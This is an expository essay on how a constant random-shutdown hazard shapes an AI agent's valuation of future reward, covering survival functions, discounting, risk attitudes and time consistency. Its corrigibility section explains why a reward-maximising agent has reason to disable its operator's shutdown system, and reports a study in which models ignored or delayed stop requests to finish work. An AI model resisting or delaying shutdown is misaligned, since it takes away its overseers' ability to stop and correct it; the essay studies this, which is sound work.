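# Random shutdown at a constant rate: what it does to an AI agent's valuation of its future, and what it implies for corrigibility

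## Background: shutdown, hazard and expected future reward

The people who run an AI agent can usually stop it before it finishes its job. The theory of sequential decisions covers how the prospect of being stopped affects the agent's choices. This matters for AI safety because a capable agent might act to avoid being stopped.

Suppose an agent transcribes an archive of scanned letters, one per step, and the archive is too large for it ever to finish. After each step, the operator's system has a 1% chance of shutting the agent down. The draws are independent, and the chance stays at 1% whatever the agent does and however many steps it has survived. Only about one run in 23,000 reaches the thousandth letter. Does an agent that gets that far have any reason to weigh its options differently than it did at the first letter?

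Most of the terms needed here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a decision-maker that senses something of its surroundings, acts on them, and has a goal that concerns them. Even a program that plays noughts and crosses meets this definition. Lawyers and safety researchers mostly have a narrower class in mind. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) reserves the term "agentic AI system" for one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Perez distinguishes such a system from a chatbot by its direct access to tools such as code, file systems and browsers. The transcribing agent meets both definitions.

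The agent's *state* is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next, including which letters remain, how legible they are, and which of its tools still work. The step number belongs in the state only if it affects what follows, as it does for an agent with a deadline. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or the probability of each available action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's goal is to make the total as large as possible. For example, the transcriber might get 1 for each letter it copies correctly and 0 for each one it botches. The designers choose these numbers, and the theory doesn't require the agent to feel anything when it receives a reward.

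The *value* V of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect, step by step, from that state onward if it follows a given policy. "Expect" here means an average over the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the agent is equally likely to copy 10 or 30 more letters, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, V is 20.

V counts only future reward, so the 999 letters already on file add nothing to it. V is also conditional on the agent still running, because there is no more reward to collect after a shutdown.

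The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a letter copied now counts for 1, one copied at the next step for 0.9, and one copied ten steps from now for about 0.35. An agent with γ = 1 values delayed rewards as much as immediate ones, while an agent with γ close to 0 chooses almost entirely by the immediate reward. One reason to discount is that a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, which makes policies hard to compare. With γ = 0.9, the same stream adds up to 10.

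Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that a discount factor can represent either of two things. It may express the time value of rewards, such as a person's preference for money now over money later. Or it may express the chance that the process ends for reasons outside the agent's control, such as "someone shutting down a robot". These can vary independently, since a perfectly patient agent can still face a high risk of shutdown. It is therefore best to give them separate symbols, with γ for the weight the agent puts on delay for its own sake and h for the chance of shutdown.

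### Hazard and survival

That chance h is the *hazard*, the probability of shutdown at the next moment given that the agent is still running. In the archive it is 1% at every step. The *survival function* s(t) is the probability, as judged from the start, that the agent is still running after t steps. Each step multiplies it by one minus the hazard, so s(1) is 0.99, s(2) is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and so on.

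The hazard at a given step is the probability of shutdown at that step given that the agent is still running. At the thousandth step the hazard is 1%, but the probability, judged from the start, that shutdown comes at exactly that step is less than one in two million, because the agent will almost certainly have stopped long before.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out both notions for a learning agent, following Sozou (1998). They treat time as continuous, so the hazard is a rate, −s′(t)/s(t), where s(t) is the survival function and s′(t) is its slope. This rate is how fast survival falls relative to its current value. A constant hazard rate is written λ.

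A hazard can vary over time. The table compares the archive's constant 1% hazard with three alternatives: a deadline the agent knows about, a hazard that rises with each step, and one that falls.

| Type of hazard | Hazard at step n | At step 1 | At step 100 | Still running after 10 steps | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
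| Known deadline | 0 before step 100, then certain shutdown | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rising | n × 0.02% | 0.02% | 2% | 99% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| Falling | 1/(50 + n) | 2% | 0.7% | 83% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

After 100 steps, about the same share of agents is still running under the constant hazard (37%) as under the rising hazard (36%), but the rising hazard is by then twice the constant one and still climbing. A single survival figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk an agent faces from then on. The constant hazard is the only one under which the remaining running time has the same distribution however much time has passed, a property statisticians call memorylessness.

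Cloud computing provides some data on which row fits a real system. Providers rent out spare machines cheaply but may take them back at any moment, so a job on such a machine is in much the same position as the transcriber. Kadupitiya, Jadhao and Sharma (2019), in *Modeling The Temporally Constrained Preemptions of Transient Cloud VMs*, launched 870 of Google's spare machines between February and April 2019 and recorded how long each one lasted. Google capped their lifetime at 24 hours. It reclaimed many machines within the first three hours, comparatively few over the long middle period, and the rest in quick succession as the limit approached. A constant hazard fitted these data badly. Engineers had been using memoryless models for Amazon's equivalent machines, which had no such cap and which Amazon reclaimed according to a fluctuating market price. A fixed upper limit on running time rules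 out a memoryless model, whatever happens before the limit.

### Pauses, shutdowns and what the agent can affect

So far "stop" has meant a permanent stop, but in practice an agent can also be stopped temporarily. An *interruption* is any outside intervention that stops or overrides the agent. It is a *pause* if the agent later resumes, and a *shutdown* if the agent never acts again and collects no further reward. The hazard and the survival function defined above apply only to shutdowns.

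Amazon's cloud service offers its customers this choice. According to AWS's *Behavior of Spot Instance interruptions*, a customer can have an interrupted machine stop, hibernate or terminate, and termination is the default. Perez recounts a much larger interruption, which affected two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. The interruption turned out to be a pause, but nobody outside could have been sure of that on June 12.

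The law does little to distinguish a pause from a shutdown. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but, as Perez notes, it doesn't specify the conditions under which the system may start again. The difference is considerable for an agent that maximises reward, because a shutdown cancels the future rewards that a pause would only postpone.

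The other distinction is between *exogenous* hazards, which nothing the agent does can change, and *endogenous* hazards, which depend on the agent's conduct. The archive's 1% is exogenous by stipulation. Researchers have also modeled endogenous hazards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance of termination depends on a cost that accumulates over all the agent's past actions, so a series of objectionable actions can bring termination closer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each action in each state its own probability that the process continues, computed from how far the action violates a constraint. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single fixed discount factor may misdescribe cases like these.

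The hazard was not entirely exogenous even for the cloud machines. Kadupitiya and colleagues noticed that completely idle machines lasted longer than busy ones, so a job could to some extent affect how long its machine lasted, though hardly by design.

A hazard can be constant over time without being exogenous, that is, independent of the agent's choices. Suppose the transcriber could disable the operator's system. Its hazard would be 1% at every step if it left the system alone and zero at every step if it disabled it. The hazard is constant in both cases, but the transcriber's choice determines its value.

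### Corrigibility

An agent with that choice might well have a reason to disable the system, and the study of corrigibility began from this worry. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, such an agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least report them), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems. But for almost any goal, an agent can achieve more if it keeps running. The transcriber gets 1 for each letter, and a shutdown forfeits every letter it would have copied afterwards, so even without any fear of death it has a reason to block the shutdown if it can do so with little effort. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting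 the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against staying on. Showing that shutdown would set back one goal therefore does not establish that the agent will resist after weighing all of them.

Current models sometimes carry on when told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents working on software tasks, cut each record off at a random point, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, which also had a tool for checking that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8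 27B on the command-line tasks. Many of the non-compliant replies gave no reason or doubted that the request was authentic, but a good number cited the work itself as their reason. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Biyani and colleagues also broke their results down by how far into the record the request arrived. On the programming problems, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest. On the command-line tasks it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on the developer sessions it hardly changed. These figures are not good evidence about the thousandth letter, because position in the record measures progress through a conversation rather than elapsed time. A model near the end of a record usually has less left to do,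 and it may resist stopping there because it is close to finishing. The transcriber's archive has no end, so the only change by the thousandth letter is the number of steps the agent has already taken.

In the thin sense used here, an agent "cares" about something if that thing affects how the agent ranks its options. To ask whether the transcriber cares how long it has run, we compare the agent at its first letter with the same agent at its thousandth, running on both occasions. To ask whether it cares about being shut down, we compare two futures open to it at a single step, one in which it goes on copying letters and one in which it stops for good. The agent is indifferent to shutdown only if, by its own preferences, it gains nothing from causing or preventing it.

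## How a constant hazard changes the value of future actions

If a transcriber faces a 1% hazard of shutdown at every step, its prospects at the thousandth letter are exactly what they were at the first. It had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting that far, but its survival doesn't mean that it is overdue for a shutdown or hard to stop. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### Survival under a constant hazard

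Each step multiplies the survival function by 1−h, so after t steps it is

s(t) = (1−h)^t,

which statisticians call geometric survival. Now take an agent that has already survived t steps. The probability that it survives another u is

s(t+u)/s(t) = (1−h)^(t+u)/(1−h)^t = (1−h)^u = s(u).

The t cancels out, so the transcriber's chance of surviving the next 100 steps is 37% both at the start and when it reaches the thousandth letter. Likewise, about half of runs end within the next 69 steps, whether they have just begun or have already lasted a thousand.

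In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ means that the probability of survival always falls at the same proportional rate, so s(t) = e^(−λt). Dividing s(t+u) by s(t) again leaves s(u). The discrete and continuous versions match when 1−h = e^(−λ), so a hazard of 1% per step corresponds to a rate of about 0.01005.

No other distribution is memoryless. Suppose s(t+u) = s(t)s(u) for all t and u. If time comes in steps, then s(2) = s(1)s(1), s(3) = s(2)s(1), and in general s(t) = s(1)^t, which is geometric survival with h = 1−s(1). If time is continuous, we can cut one unit of time into n equal parts. Then s(1) = s(1/n)^n, so s(1/n) is the nth root of s(1), and s(m/n) = s(1)^(m/n) for every fraction m/n. Survival never rises over time, so its value at an irrational time t lies between its values at fractions on either side. As those fractions approach t, both values approach s(1)^t, so the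 formula holds there too. With λ = −ln s(1), the formula becomes e^(−λt). The only exceptions are s(1) = 1, where the agent never stops, and s(1) = 0, where it stops at once.

So if the hazard is not constant, for example because there is a deadline or the operator grows more trusting, the remaining running time depends on how long the agent has already run.

### The value of carrying on

Consider an agent that earns the same reward r at every step. It collects r now. With probability h the operator's system then shuts it down, and it earns nothing more. With probability 1−h it is still running one step later. Its prospects are then the same as they were before, so the future is again worth V, which the agent discounts once because it lies one step away. This gives

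V = r + γ(1−h)V, and hence V = r/(1−γ(1−h)).

The *effective discount factor* β = γ(1−h) combines the agent's own discount factor γ with its probability 1−h of avoiding shutdown at each step.

For a perfectly patient transcriber, with r = 1, γ = 1 and h = 0.01, the formula gives V = 100. The agent can expect to copy 100 letters when it starts, and another 100 if it is still running after step 500. The letters it has already copied don't reduce this number, as they would if it had a fixed total to copy.

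An agent with a known deadline does have a fixed number of steps to use up. If it is certain to copy exactly 100 letters and then stop, its value starts at 100, the same as under the constant hazard, but falls to 50 after 50 letters and to 1 just before the last letter. The rising hazard in the earlier table, which goes up by 0.02 percentage points a step, falls between these cases, with a value of about 88 at the start, 54 after 50 letters and 38 after 100. Under the falling hazard, the chance of surviving t steps is 50/(50+t). These chances add up to infinity, so a perfectly patient agent can't use expected total reward to compare policies that all earn something at every step.

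Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive an equation that covers any hazard that varies with time. For an agent with a steady reward rate r and no decisions to make, it reduces to

λ(t)V(t) = r + V′(t),

where λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t and V′(t) is the rate at which the value changes. The left side is the expected loss from shutdown per unit of time. If the hazard is constant, V can stay constant as well, at r/λ. Before a known deadline the hazard is zero, so V′ = −r, and the agent's value drops by exactly the reward it has just collected. In the general problem, where the agent also moves between states and chooses actions, Schultheis and colleagues find the same contrast. Under a constant hazard, both the best value and the best policy depend on time only through the state. Under other hazards they depend on the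 date as well.

### How the hazard affects choices

The agent's choice between an earlier and a later reward depends on the size of the hazard, but not on the date of the offer. Suppose someone offers a patient agent 10 units of reward now or 30 units after 100 steps, and the agent can collect the 30 only if it is still running. At a hazard of 1% per step, the later reward is worth 30 × 0.99^100, or about 11, so the agent waits. At 2%, it is worth 30 × 0.98^100, or about 4, so the agent takes the 10. The break-even hazard is just under 1.1%. At any given hazard, the agent makes the same choice whether the offer comes at step 0 or step 5,000.

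The hazard also affects how much preparation is worth doing. Suppose the transcriber can stop copying for k steps to set up a better text-recognition tool, after which it will copy an average of 1.5 letters per step. At a hazard of 1%, the agent's future is worth 150 once the tool is running, compared with 100 without it. But the agent has to survive the set-up to benefit, so the plan is worth 150 × 0.99^k at the outset. This exceeds 100 if the set-up takes 40 steps or fewer. At a hazard of 2%, the limit is 20 steps.

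An agent under a high constant hazard therefore looks short-sighted. It prefers quick rewards and skips long preparations, as much late in its run as early on.

### Why a hazard is equivalent to discounting

A theorem implies that someone who watched only these choices could not tell whether the agent was patient and at risk of shutdown or impatient and safe.

Let r_t be the reward the agent would receive at step t if it were still running, where the present step is t = 0. The agent collects r_t only if it has survived t draws, which has probability (1−h)^t. If the draws are independent of everything else, its expected total reward is the sum of (1−h)^t × E[r_t] over all t, where E stands for the expected value. An agent that can't be stopped but has a discount factor of γ = 1−h computes the same sum.

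Dewanto and Gallagher give this identity for a running time with a geometric distribution and credit it to Puterman's 1994 textbook. Fedus and colleagues prove a version that holds for every policy, state and first action. They multiply each transition probability by e^(−λ), and the remaining 1 − e^(−λ) is the chance of shutdown at each step. Since the two agents assign the same value to every policy, the same policies are best for both.

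Fedus and colleagues point to a practical use for this result. Developers often train a system in a simulation where nothing interrupts it, then deploy it where something might. Training with a discount factor prepares the system for the corresponding hazard without simulating it.

When an impatient agent also faces a constant hazard, the two discount factors multiply. An agent with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01 has β = 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 50 to it, half of what it would be worth with either effect alone. But a small hazard has little effect on how a very impatient agent values its future. With γ = 0.9, the same stream is worth 10 without a hazard and about 9.2 with a hazard of 1%.

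The equivalence holds only for expected values. The impatient agent runs forever, while the patient one stops after 100 steps on average. The equivalence also requires that the agent's actions cannot affect the hazard rate.

### Uncertain lifetimes in economics

Economists worked with this idea long before reinforcement learning took it up. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied people who must decide how much to spend and save without knowing how long they will live. In Yaari's model, expected lifetime utility is the integral of

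s(t) × α(t) × u(c(t))

over all ages t. Here c(t) is consumption at age t, u(c(t)) is the satisfaction it brings, and α(t) is the weight the person puts on satisfaction at that age for its own sake. The survival function s(t) enters as a further weight.

Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, derives that weight from uncertainty about how long a person will live. A life of known length T is worth the sum of its weighted satisfactions up to T. If T is uncertain, satisfaction at age t counts only if the person lives that long, so its weight is multiplied by s(t), the probability of surviving to t. The person therefore discounts the future at the mortality rate plus their own rate of time preference. This is the continuous-time form of β = γ(1−h), with rates added instead of factors multiplied.

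Yaari's formula allows mortality to vary with age, as it does for people. Blanchard made the mortality rate constant in a 1985 model of economic growth. Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* illustrates this with someone who has lived a thousand years and is no likelier to die in the coming year than someone born yesterday. The assumption is convenient because everyone alive has the same remaining life expectancy, so an economist can add up the decisions of all generations without tracking how old anyone is. Likewise, the transcriber's risk of shutdown is the same at its thousandth letter as at its first.

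A constant hazard can also threaten the reward instead of the agent. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen, while crows may arrive first and eat them all. If the crows arrive at a constant rate r, berries worth V at time T are worth e^(−rT)V now. The blackbird should discount the berries just as it would if it risked dying at rate r before they ripened.

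### Conditions for the result

The agent's value is the same at the first letter and the thousandth only if the hazard is constant and the agent knows the rate. An agent unsure of the rate can learn about it from having survived, so its beliefs at the thousandth letter differ from those at the first.

The environment must also work the same way at every date, and the agent must be in the same state at the two dates. If the archivists put the most legible letters at the front, the agent's future is worth less at the thousandth letter than at the first, even though the hazard hasn't changed. The value also changes if the agent improves with practice. In both cases, the cause is a change in state.

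The value of a given state stays the same over time even if the agent's actions affect its chance of shutdown, as long as each action's chance is fixed. An agent in that state still has the same options with the same consequences at every date.

The last two conditions concern the agent's objective. The agent must maximise the sum of its rewards, with or without discounting, and it must be *risk-neutral*, meaning it judges an uncertain total only by its average. V already meets both conditions because it is an expected sum.

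To see what can happen without them, suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its total reward, so each further unit matters less the more it already has. It is about to collect its last reward and can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has no reward so far, the expected square root is √4 = 2 for the sure option and half of √10, or about 1.58, for the gamble, so it takes the sure 4.

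If the same agent already has 100 units from earlier steps, the sure option leads to √104, about 10.20, while the gamble gives the average of √110 and √100, about 10.24, so the agent gambles. It prefers the gamble as soon as it has more than 2.25 units. A transcriber with this objective would take the sure option at its first letter and gamble at its thousandth, even though the offer and the risk of shutdown are the same.

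Counting the banked reward as part of the state repairs the result. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this running total the agent's *stock*. They prove that for many objectives other than the expected sum, an agent that can see its stock needs no further record of its history and can use one fixed policy throughout. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong, using the initial stock to set its target score, and it reached various scores within a range. For the square-root transcriber, the first and thousandth letters no longer count as the same state, because the stock differs.

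### Attitudes to risk under a constant hazard

Hazard and discounting also stop being equivalent when an agent is risk-averse. Compare two agents that earn 1 at every step. The first can't be stopped and has γ = 0.99, so its discounted total is certain to be 100. The second doesn't discount, but faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Its total is 100 on average, but could be 5 or 300. A risk-neutral agent would value the two prospects equally, while a risk-averse one would prefer the first.

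Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that this gap can be arbitrarily large and can lead to very different policies. One of the measures they use, the *entropic risk measure*, replaces the average of an uncertain total X with

−(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aX)],

where a larger a means more caution. The certain total is worth 100 under this measure, whatever the value of a. The total under a 1% hazard is worth about 70 if a = 0.01 and only about 24 if a = 0.1. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to represent random termination for a risk-averse agent.

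Under the same measure, risk neutrality isn't strictly necessary for indifference to elapsed time. If the agent already has b units banked, e^(−a(b+X)) splits into e^(−ab) times e^(−aX). The first factor is the same for every option, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The square-root agent's choices can still depend on how much it has banked, because its caution does. Su and colleagues prove that one fixed policy is optimal for an agent with the exponential attitude to risk and no discounting, provided that its run is sure to end eventually and its best value is finite. If the agent also discounts, its best policy generally changes with time, because later rewards are smaller when seen from the start and this kind of caution fades as the stakes shrink.

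Risk aversion can also make an agent behave more impatiently than the hazard alone would justify. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, points out that Yaari's standard treatment of uncertain survival amounts to assuming that people are risk-neutral about how long they live. Someone averse to this risk especially wants to avoid a life that is both short and poor. They can't rule out a short life, but they can consume more early on, so that a short life would not also be a poor one. This looks like impatience, even in someone who places no value on having things sooner for its own sake.

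Bommier's later paper gives a formula for this effect. It applies a curved function φ to the total satisfaction of a life, much as the square-root agent does to reward. If φ has constant risk aversion a, the hazard rate is a constant λ, and the agent earns 1 per unit of time, the discount rate is λ + a. With both at 0.01, the agent discounts at 2% per step, as if the hazard were twice its actual size. The discount rate still doesn't depend on elapsed time.

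When φ is the square root, the discount rate depends on elapsed time. At a hazard of 1%, the formula gives a discount rate of about 2.5% per step at the tenth letter and about 1.05% at the thousandth. By then the agent has accumulated so much value that an early shutdown can no longer leave it with a very low total, so it discounts at little more than the hazard. This agrees with Bommier's earlier finding that constant risk aversion about length of life leads to roughly exponential discounting, while risk aversion that declines hyperbolically leads to roughly hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls over time.

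All of these agents weight possible outcomes by their true probabilities. People often give certainty extra weight, so a small drop from 100% matters more to them than the same proportional drop from 50%. In 2008 Halevy combined this *certainty effect* with a constant hazard. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2020) describes the model as one in which only present consumption is certain and the decision-maker applies a weighting function to each probability of surviving to a later date.

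Suppose a patient agent with a 1% hazard per step multiplies every probability below 1 by 0.9 and leaves certainty unchanged. Given a choice between a reward of 10 now and 11 after five steps, a risk-neutral agent would value the 11 at about 10.5 and wait, but this agent values it at about 9.4 and takes the 10. If both rewards are postponed by 100 steps, neither is certain, so the factor of 0.9 applies to both and the agent prefers the 11. If it is still running 100 steps later and can choose again, it will switch to the 10, which has become certain.

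Suppose an agent discounts future rewards only because it faces a constant, known hazard. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that its choice between two rewards with fixed dates does not depend on when it decides if and only if its attitude to risk satisfies the *independence axiom*. For simple gambles, this axiom requires that multiplying the chances of winning by the same factor never reverses a preference. Each step the agent survives raises its chances of collecting either reward by the same factor, so under the axiom, waiting does not reverse its preference.

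Halevy had claimed that a decision-maker who is most impatient about the immediate present must also show the certainty effect. A later corrigendum, *Strotz meets Allais*, withdrew that claim and restored the link only where the pattern of impatience does not depend on the units of time. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, had found that each behaviour implies the other in continuous time, but had established only one direction in discrete time.

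If the agent that overweights certainty were offered 10 now or 11 in five steps, it would make the same choice at its first letter as at its thousandth. How long it has run doesn't affect its choices, but it still doesn't keep to its own plans.

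## Indifference to elapsed time, stationarity and time consistency

An agent with a known deadline behaves in the opposite way to one that overweights certainty. Its choices change as the deadline approaches, but it may still be following the plan it made at the start. Indifference to elapsed time and sticking to a plan are therefore different properties, and a constant hazard by itself guarantees only the first.

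### Three properties of a ranking

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the properties by comparing how someone ranks dated payments on different dates. Write (x, t) for a reward of x at date t, and ∼_t for the indifference of an agent that is running at date t. Let t′ be a later date, and let a and b be two delays. The definitions compare three statements:

- **Offer:** (x, t+a) ∼_t (y, t+b). At date t, the agent is indifferent between x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b.
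- **Plan:** (x, t′+a) ∼_t (y, t′+b). At date t, the agent is indifferent between the same two rewards with both delays counted from t′ instead.
- **Later choice:** (x, t′+a) ∼_t′ (y, t′+b). When t′ arrives, the agent is indifferent between the postponed rewards.

Preferences are *stationary* if Offer ⇔ Plan for all rewards, dates and delays. This means that postponing both rewards equally never changes how the agent ranks them at a given date.

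Preferences are *time invariant* if Offer ⇔ Later choice. Such an agent ranks rewards by their delay from the present, in the same way at every date. Halevy calls this evaluation in "stopwatch time".

Preferences are *time consistent* if Plan ⇔ Later choice, meaning that the agent's ranking of rewards with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If preferences are stationary and time invariant, then Plan ⇔ Offer ⇔ Later choice, so they are time consistent. If they are stationary and time consistent, then Offer ⇔ Plan ⇔ Later choice, so they are time invariant. If they are time invariant and time consistent, then Offer ⇔ Later choice ⇔ Plan, so they are stationary.

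Indifference to elapsed time is time invariance, which means the transcriber answers the same offer, with the same delays, in the same way at its first letter and at its thousandth. Time consistency concerns whether it would have predicted its later answer.

Halevy also tested how often people have one of these properties without the others. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and various sums paid a week later. They made these choices once with the $100 payable that day and once with it payable in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again with the $100 payable that day. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 had all three properties, 15 were only time consistent, 25 were only stationary, 12 were only time invariant, and 24 had none of the properties. These counts treat a one-dollar difference between answers as real, and if we ignore differences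 that small, the number with all three properties rises to 56.

### Why time consistency allows any known hazard

The question of when people keep to their plans goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz pointed out that someone may give a special weight to champagne on September 26 because that day is their birthday, or because it is a certain number of days away. Only the second kind of weight can change as the day approaches. Strotz proved that people whose weights depend on distance keep to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay. Otherwise, they must either bind themselves in advance or settle for the best plan they will actually follow.

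Strotz left out risk. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, added an uncertain lifetime. Let φ(d) be the weight an agent puts on a delay of d for its own sake, and let s be the survival function. If the agent is Bayesian, it updates its chances of survival by conditioning on having survived so far. At date k, it therefore gives a reward at date t the weight

s(t)/s(k) × φ(t−k).

To compare rewards at two dates t₁ and t₂, the agent needs only the ratio of their weights:

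s(t₂)/s(t₁) × φ(t₂−k)/φ(t₁−k).

The present date k drops out of the survival term whatever the hazard, so only φ can make the agent change its mind. If φ(d) = γ^d, the second ratio is γ^(t₂−t₁), and k drops out there too. Halevy proves that no other φ has this property, apart from constant multiples of γ^d. A Bayesian agent is therefore time consistent exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, including the perfectly patient case γ = 1.

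Rationality therefore does not require a constant hazard. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, and people can take this into account without contradicting their earlier plans.

Time invariance requires a constant hazard, at least for an agent that knows its hazard and has a fixed γ. At date k, a reward after a delay of d has weight γ^d × s(k+d)/s(k). This weight is the same for every k only if s(k+d)/s(k) = s(d), which is the memoryless property.

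### Discount weights that change with age

Halevy's agent changes its weights with age because its chances of survival change. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow them to change for any reason. Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time consistent if and only if, for every age k, there is a number α_k such that

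w(k, t) = α_k × w(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down as it ages, but only by a common factor. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number can't change which plan is best. If the ratio between two weights changed, the agent would rank some pair of rewards one way when young and the other way when old.

A *fixed lifetime* passes this test. The agent gives weight 1 to every reward up to a known last step and 0 to every reward after it. These weights don't change as the agent ages, so it has no reason to revise its plan, even though it has fewer steps left to plan for.

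A *constant horizon* is not time-consistent. Suppose an agent always gives weight 1 to the current reward and the next one, and 0 to anything later. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, such an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At step 1 the agent plans to collect 2/3 at step 2, but at step 2 it prefers to wait for the 3/4 at step 3. It therefore waits forever and collects nothing.

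A patient agent with a known, constant 10% hazard faces the same choice. Judged at the start, collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58 respectively, so the agent plans to collect at step 3, and it does so if it is still running then. Both agents are time invariant, but only the one with the constant hazard ever acts on its plan.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behaviour in a simulation. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or spend six steps earning 1,000. With one setting of a hyperbolic discount curve, it planned at each of 200 steps to take the 4 now and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step. It never started, so it finished with 792 instead of the 33,000 it could have earned.

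Writers often blur these distinctions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Strotz with showing that discount rates that vary over time make preferences inconsistent. This is true if the rate varies with distance from the present, but not if it varies with the calendar date, as the fixed lifetime shows. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on rewards for training robots, derives exponential discounting from a principle it calls "time-consistency (or memorylessness)". Time consistency alone does not imply exponential discounting, since an agent with a deadline is time consistent but does not discount exponentially.

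### Four agents compared

Suppose someone offers an agent 20 units of reward now or 23 after ten steps. The table shows each agent's choice at step 1, the choice it plans at step 1 for the same offer at step 100, and the choice it makes at step 100 if it is still running. The first three agents are perfectly patient. The last faces no hazard but multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + 0.02d), always measuring d from the current step.

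| Agent | Choice at step 1 | Plan for step 100 | Choice at step 100 | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant hazard of 1% | 23 | 23 | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known deadline, with certain shutdown after step 100 | 23 | 20 | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Known rising hazard, n × 0.02% at step n | 23 | 20 | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic curve restarted at every step | 20 | 23 | 20 | No | Yes | No |

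A single offer can show only that a property fails. The "yes" entries follow from the formulas for the weights.

Under the rising hazard, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving the ten steps if they begin at the start, but only an 81% chance if they begin at step 100. At step 100 the 23 is therefore worth about 18.6, so the agent takes the 20, as it had planned all along.

The hyperbolic agent resembles one under the falling hazard from the earlier table, 1/(50 + n) at step n. The survival function for that hazard, 50/(50 + d), equals 1/(1 + 0.02d), so if the second agent is patient, the two rank everything alike at step 1. Both take the 20 and plan to wait for the 23 at step 100. When step 100 arrives, the agent under the falling hazard does wait, because it has survived the more dangerous early steps and now has a 94% chance of lasting ten more, which makes the 23 worth about 21.6. The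 hyperbolic agent restarts its discount curve from step 100 and takes the 20.

Developers face the same choice when they build hyperbolic discounting into a learning system. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) keep a single discount curve running from the start, so the agent's best policy changes with the date, but the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. They criticise the earlier method of Fedus and colleagues for imposing a fixed policy on this problem. The time-dependent version performed better in their experiments, which included Atari games.

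### An agent without a clock

An agent may also act the same at every age because it can't tell how old it is. Suppose the transcriber will be shut down after exactly 100 letters, but it has no clock and every step looks the same to it. Only one of the 100 steps ends in shutdown, so as far as the agent can tell, it faces a 1% hazard at every step.

The transcriber can even learn the value that goes with a constant 1% hazard. Many learning algorithms *bootstrap*, meaning they estimate a state's value from the next reward plus their own current estimate of the next state's value. The transcriber's estimate settles at 100, as it would under that constant hazard, although the true value falls with every letter copied.

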